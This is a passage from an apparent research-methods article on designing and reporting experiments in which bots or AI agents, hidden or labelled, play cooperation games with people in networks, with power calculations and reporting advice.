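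Researchers can run some sessions in a supervised laboratory and compare them with the online results. They can also ask participants afterwards how many other players they think used AI. A rule against AI use is sensible, but it should have the same wording in every group, because the experiment in Bonn suggests that people contribute less when they read that others may consult AI.

### A worked design

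Researchers could test whether generous bots raise cooperation by comparing networks of people with networks that also contain hidden bots. If cooperation rises, they won't know whether it would also rise with disclosed bots. To find out, they need to vary both how the bots play and whether players can identify them.

The network could have 24 players with five neighbours each, the arrangement that Suri and Watts used. If the team places four bots so that they share no neighbours and are not linked to one another, each of the 20 people has exactly one bot neighbour. In each of 20 rounds, every player decides separately for each neighbour whether to pay 5 cents to give that neighbour 10 cents. The full design has five arms:

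| Arm | How the bots play | Are the bots labelled? | People per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | No bots | – | 24 |
| Ordinary, hidden | Copy recorded human choices | No | 20 |
| Ordinary, labelled | Copy recorded human choices | Yes | 20 |
| Generous, hidden | Always cooperate | No | 20 |
| Generous, labelled | Always cooperate | Yes | 20 |

Participants in every arm read that some networks in the study include programs, and that the software marks the programs in some networks but not in others. They also read who receives the programs' earnings. The team records human choices for the ordinary bots in a few early networks, then randomly assigns new networks to the five arms.

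The four arms with bots separate the effect of the bots' behavior from the effect of labeling them as bots. The people-only arm tests how well the ordinary bots imitate people. It is also the baseline for measuring how much a designer who must disclose the bots would gain by adding generous ones.

Counting each network as one observation, the team needs the following number for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two arms:

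networks per arm ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between networks ÷ difference)²

First-round cooperation in Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between networks. Cooperation is likely to vary more between networks in later rounds, so the team might assume 15. Detecting a ten-point difference in cooperation would then take 15.7 × (15 ÷ 10)² ≈ 36 networks per arm, or 180 networks and 3,744 people across the five arms.

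Labelling the bots would barely change overall cooperation, however, because only one neighbour in five is a bot. The team should instead calculate how much less often people in each network cooperate with bots than with human neighbours, and compare this gap between labelled and hidden networks. When the bots are labelled, players know that everyone else is human, so the gap isn't narrowed by people suspecting their human neighbours of being bots. Any gap in the hidden networks must come from how the bots play.

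If this gap has a standard deviation of ten points between networks, which a pilot would have to confirm, 36 networks per arm are enough to detect a label effect of about seven points for one kind of bot, or about five points averaged over both kinds. The exploitation view predicts a larger penalty for generous bots, but the team could test this only if the two penalties differed by at least about nine points.

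A team that cannot run the full design could drop the ordinary bots. The remaining three arms would need 2,304 people and would show how generous bots affect cooperation with and without a label. But the team could not tell whether any effect came from the bots' generosity or would have occurred with any program.

Dropouts are a practical problem in networks of this size. If each person has a 3 per cent chance of leaving early, nearly half of the networks with 20 people will lose at least one person (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 per cent). The team has to decide beforehand how to handle dropouts. Letting a program take over would add an extra, unlabelled bot to the network.

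### What to report

Other researchers need certain details to interpret an experiment of this kind, and published articles often omit some of them:

- **The exact wording.** This includes what people read in groups without bots. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment in which people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments".
- **What participants read about the algorithm, and how it worked.** For a language model, the report should include the version and the full prompt. Researchers should also publish the agent's moves in each round, because people and agents respond to one another. Yasseri and colleagues recommend following both over time for this reason.
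- **Who receives the agent's earnings.** Researchers should state this even if participants read nothing about it, since participants will form their own ideas.
- **What participants believed about their partners.** They should predict a partner's move before they choose, but questions about whether the partner is human should come at the end, so that they don't create suspicion. Researchers should give results for everyone as well as for those who believed the label. People may start to doubt a label because of how the partner plays, so excluding the doubters can bias the comparison.
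- **The order of partners.** A person's first partner can affect how they treat the next one, and the results from Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin show how much this can matter.

In one of their studies, some participants made their choices for human partners first and others for computer partners first. These are the shares they classified as conditional cooperators:

| | With humans | With computers |
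|---|---|---|
| Humans first (164 people) | 74% | 62% |
| Computers first (192 people) | 69% | 73% |

People who started with humans were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate conditionally with computers than with humans, while those who started with computers were slightly more likely to do so with computers. In the first task alone, the rates were almost the same, at 74 per cent with humans and 73 per cent with computers. The average contribution in that task was still lower with computers (6.0 against 7.1), so the order of the tasks affected the gap in conditional cooperation much more than the gap in contributions.
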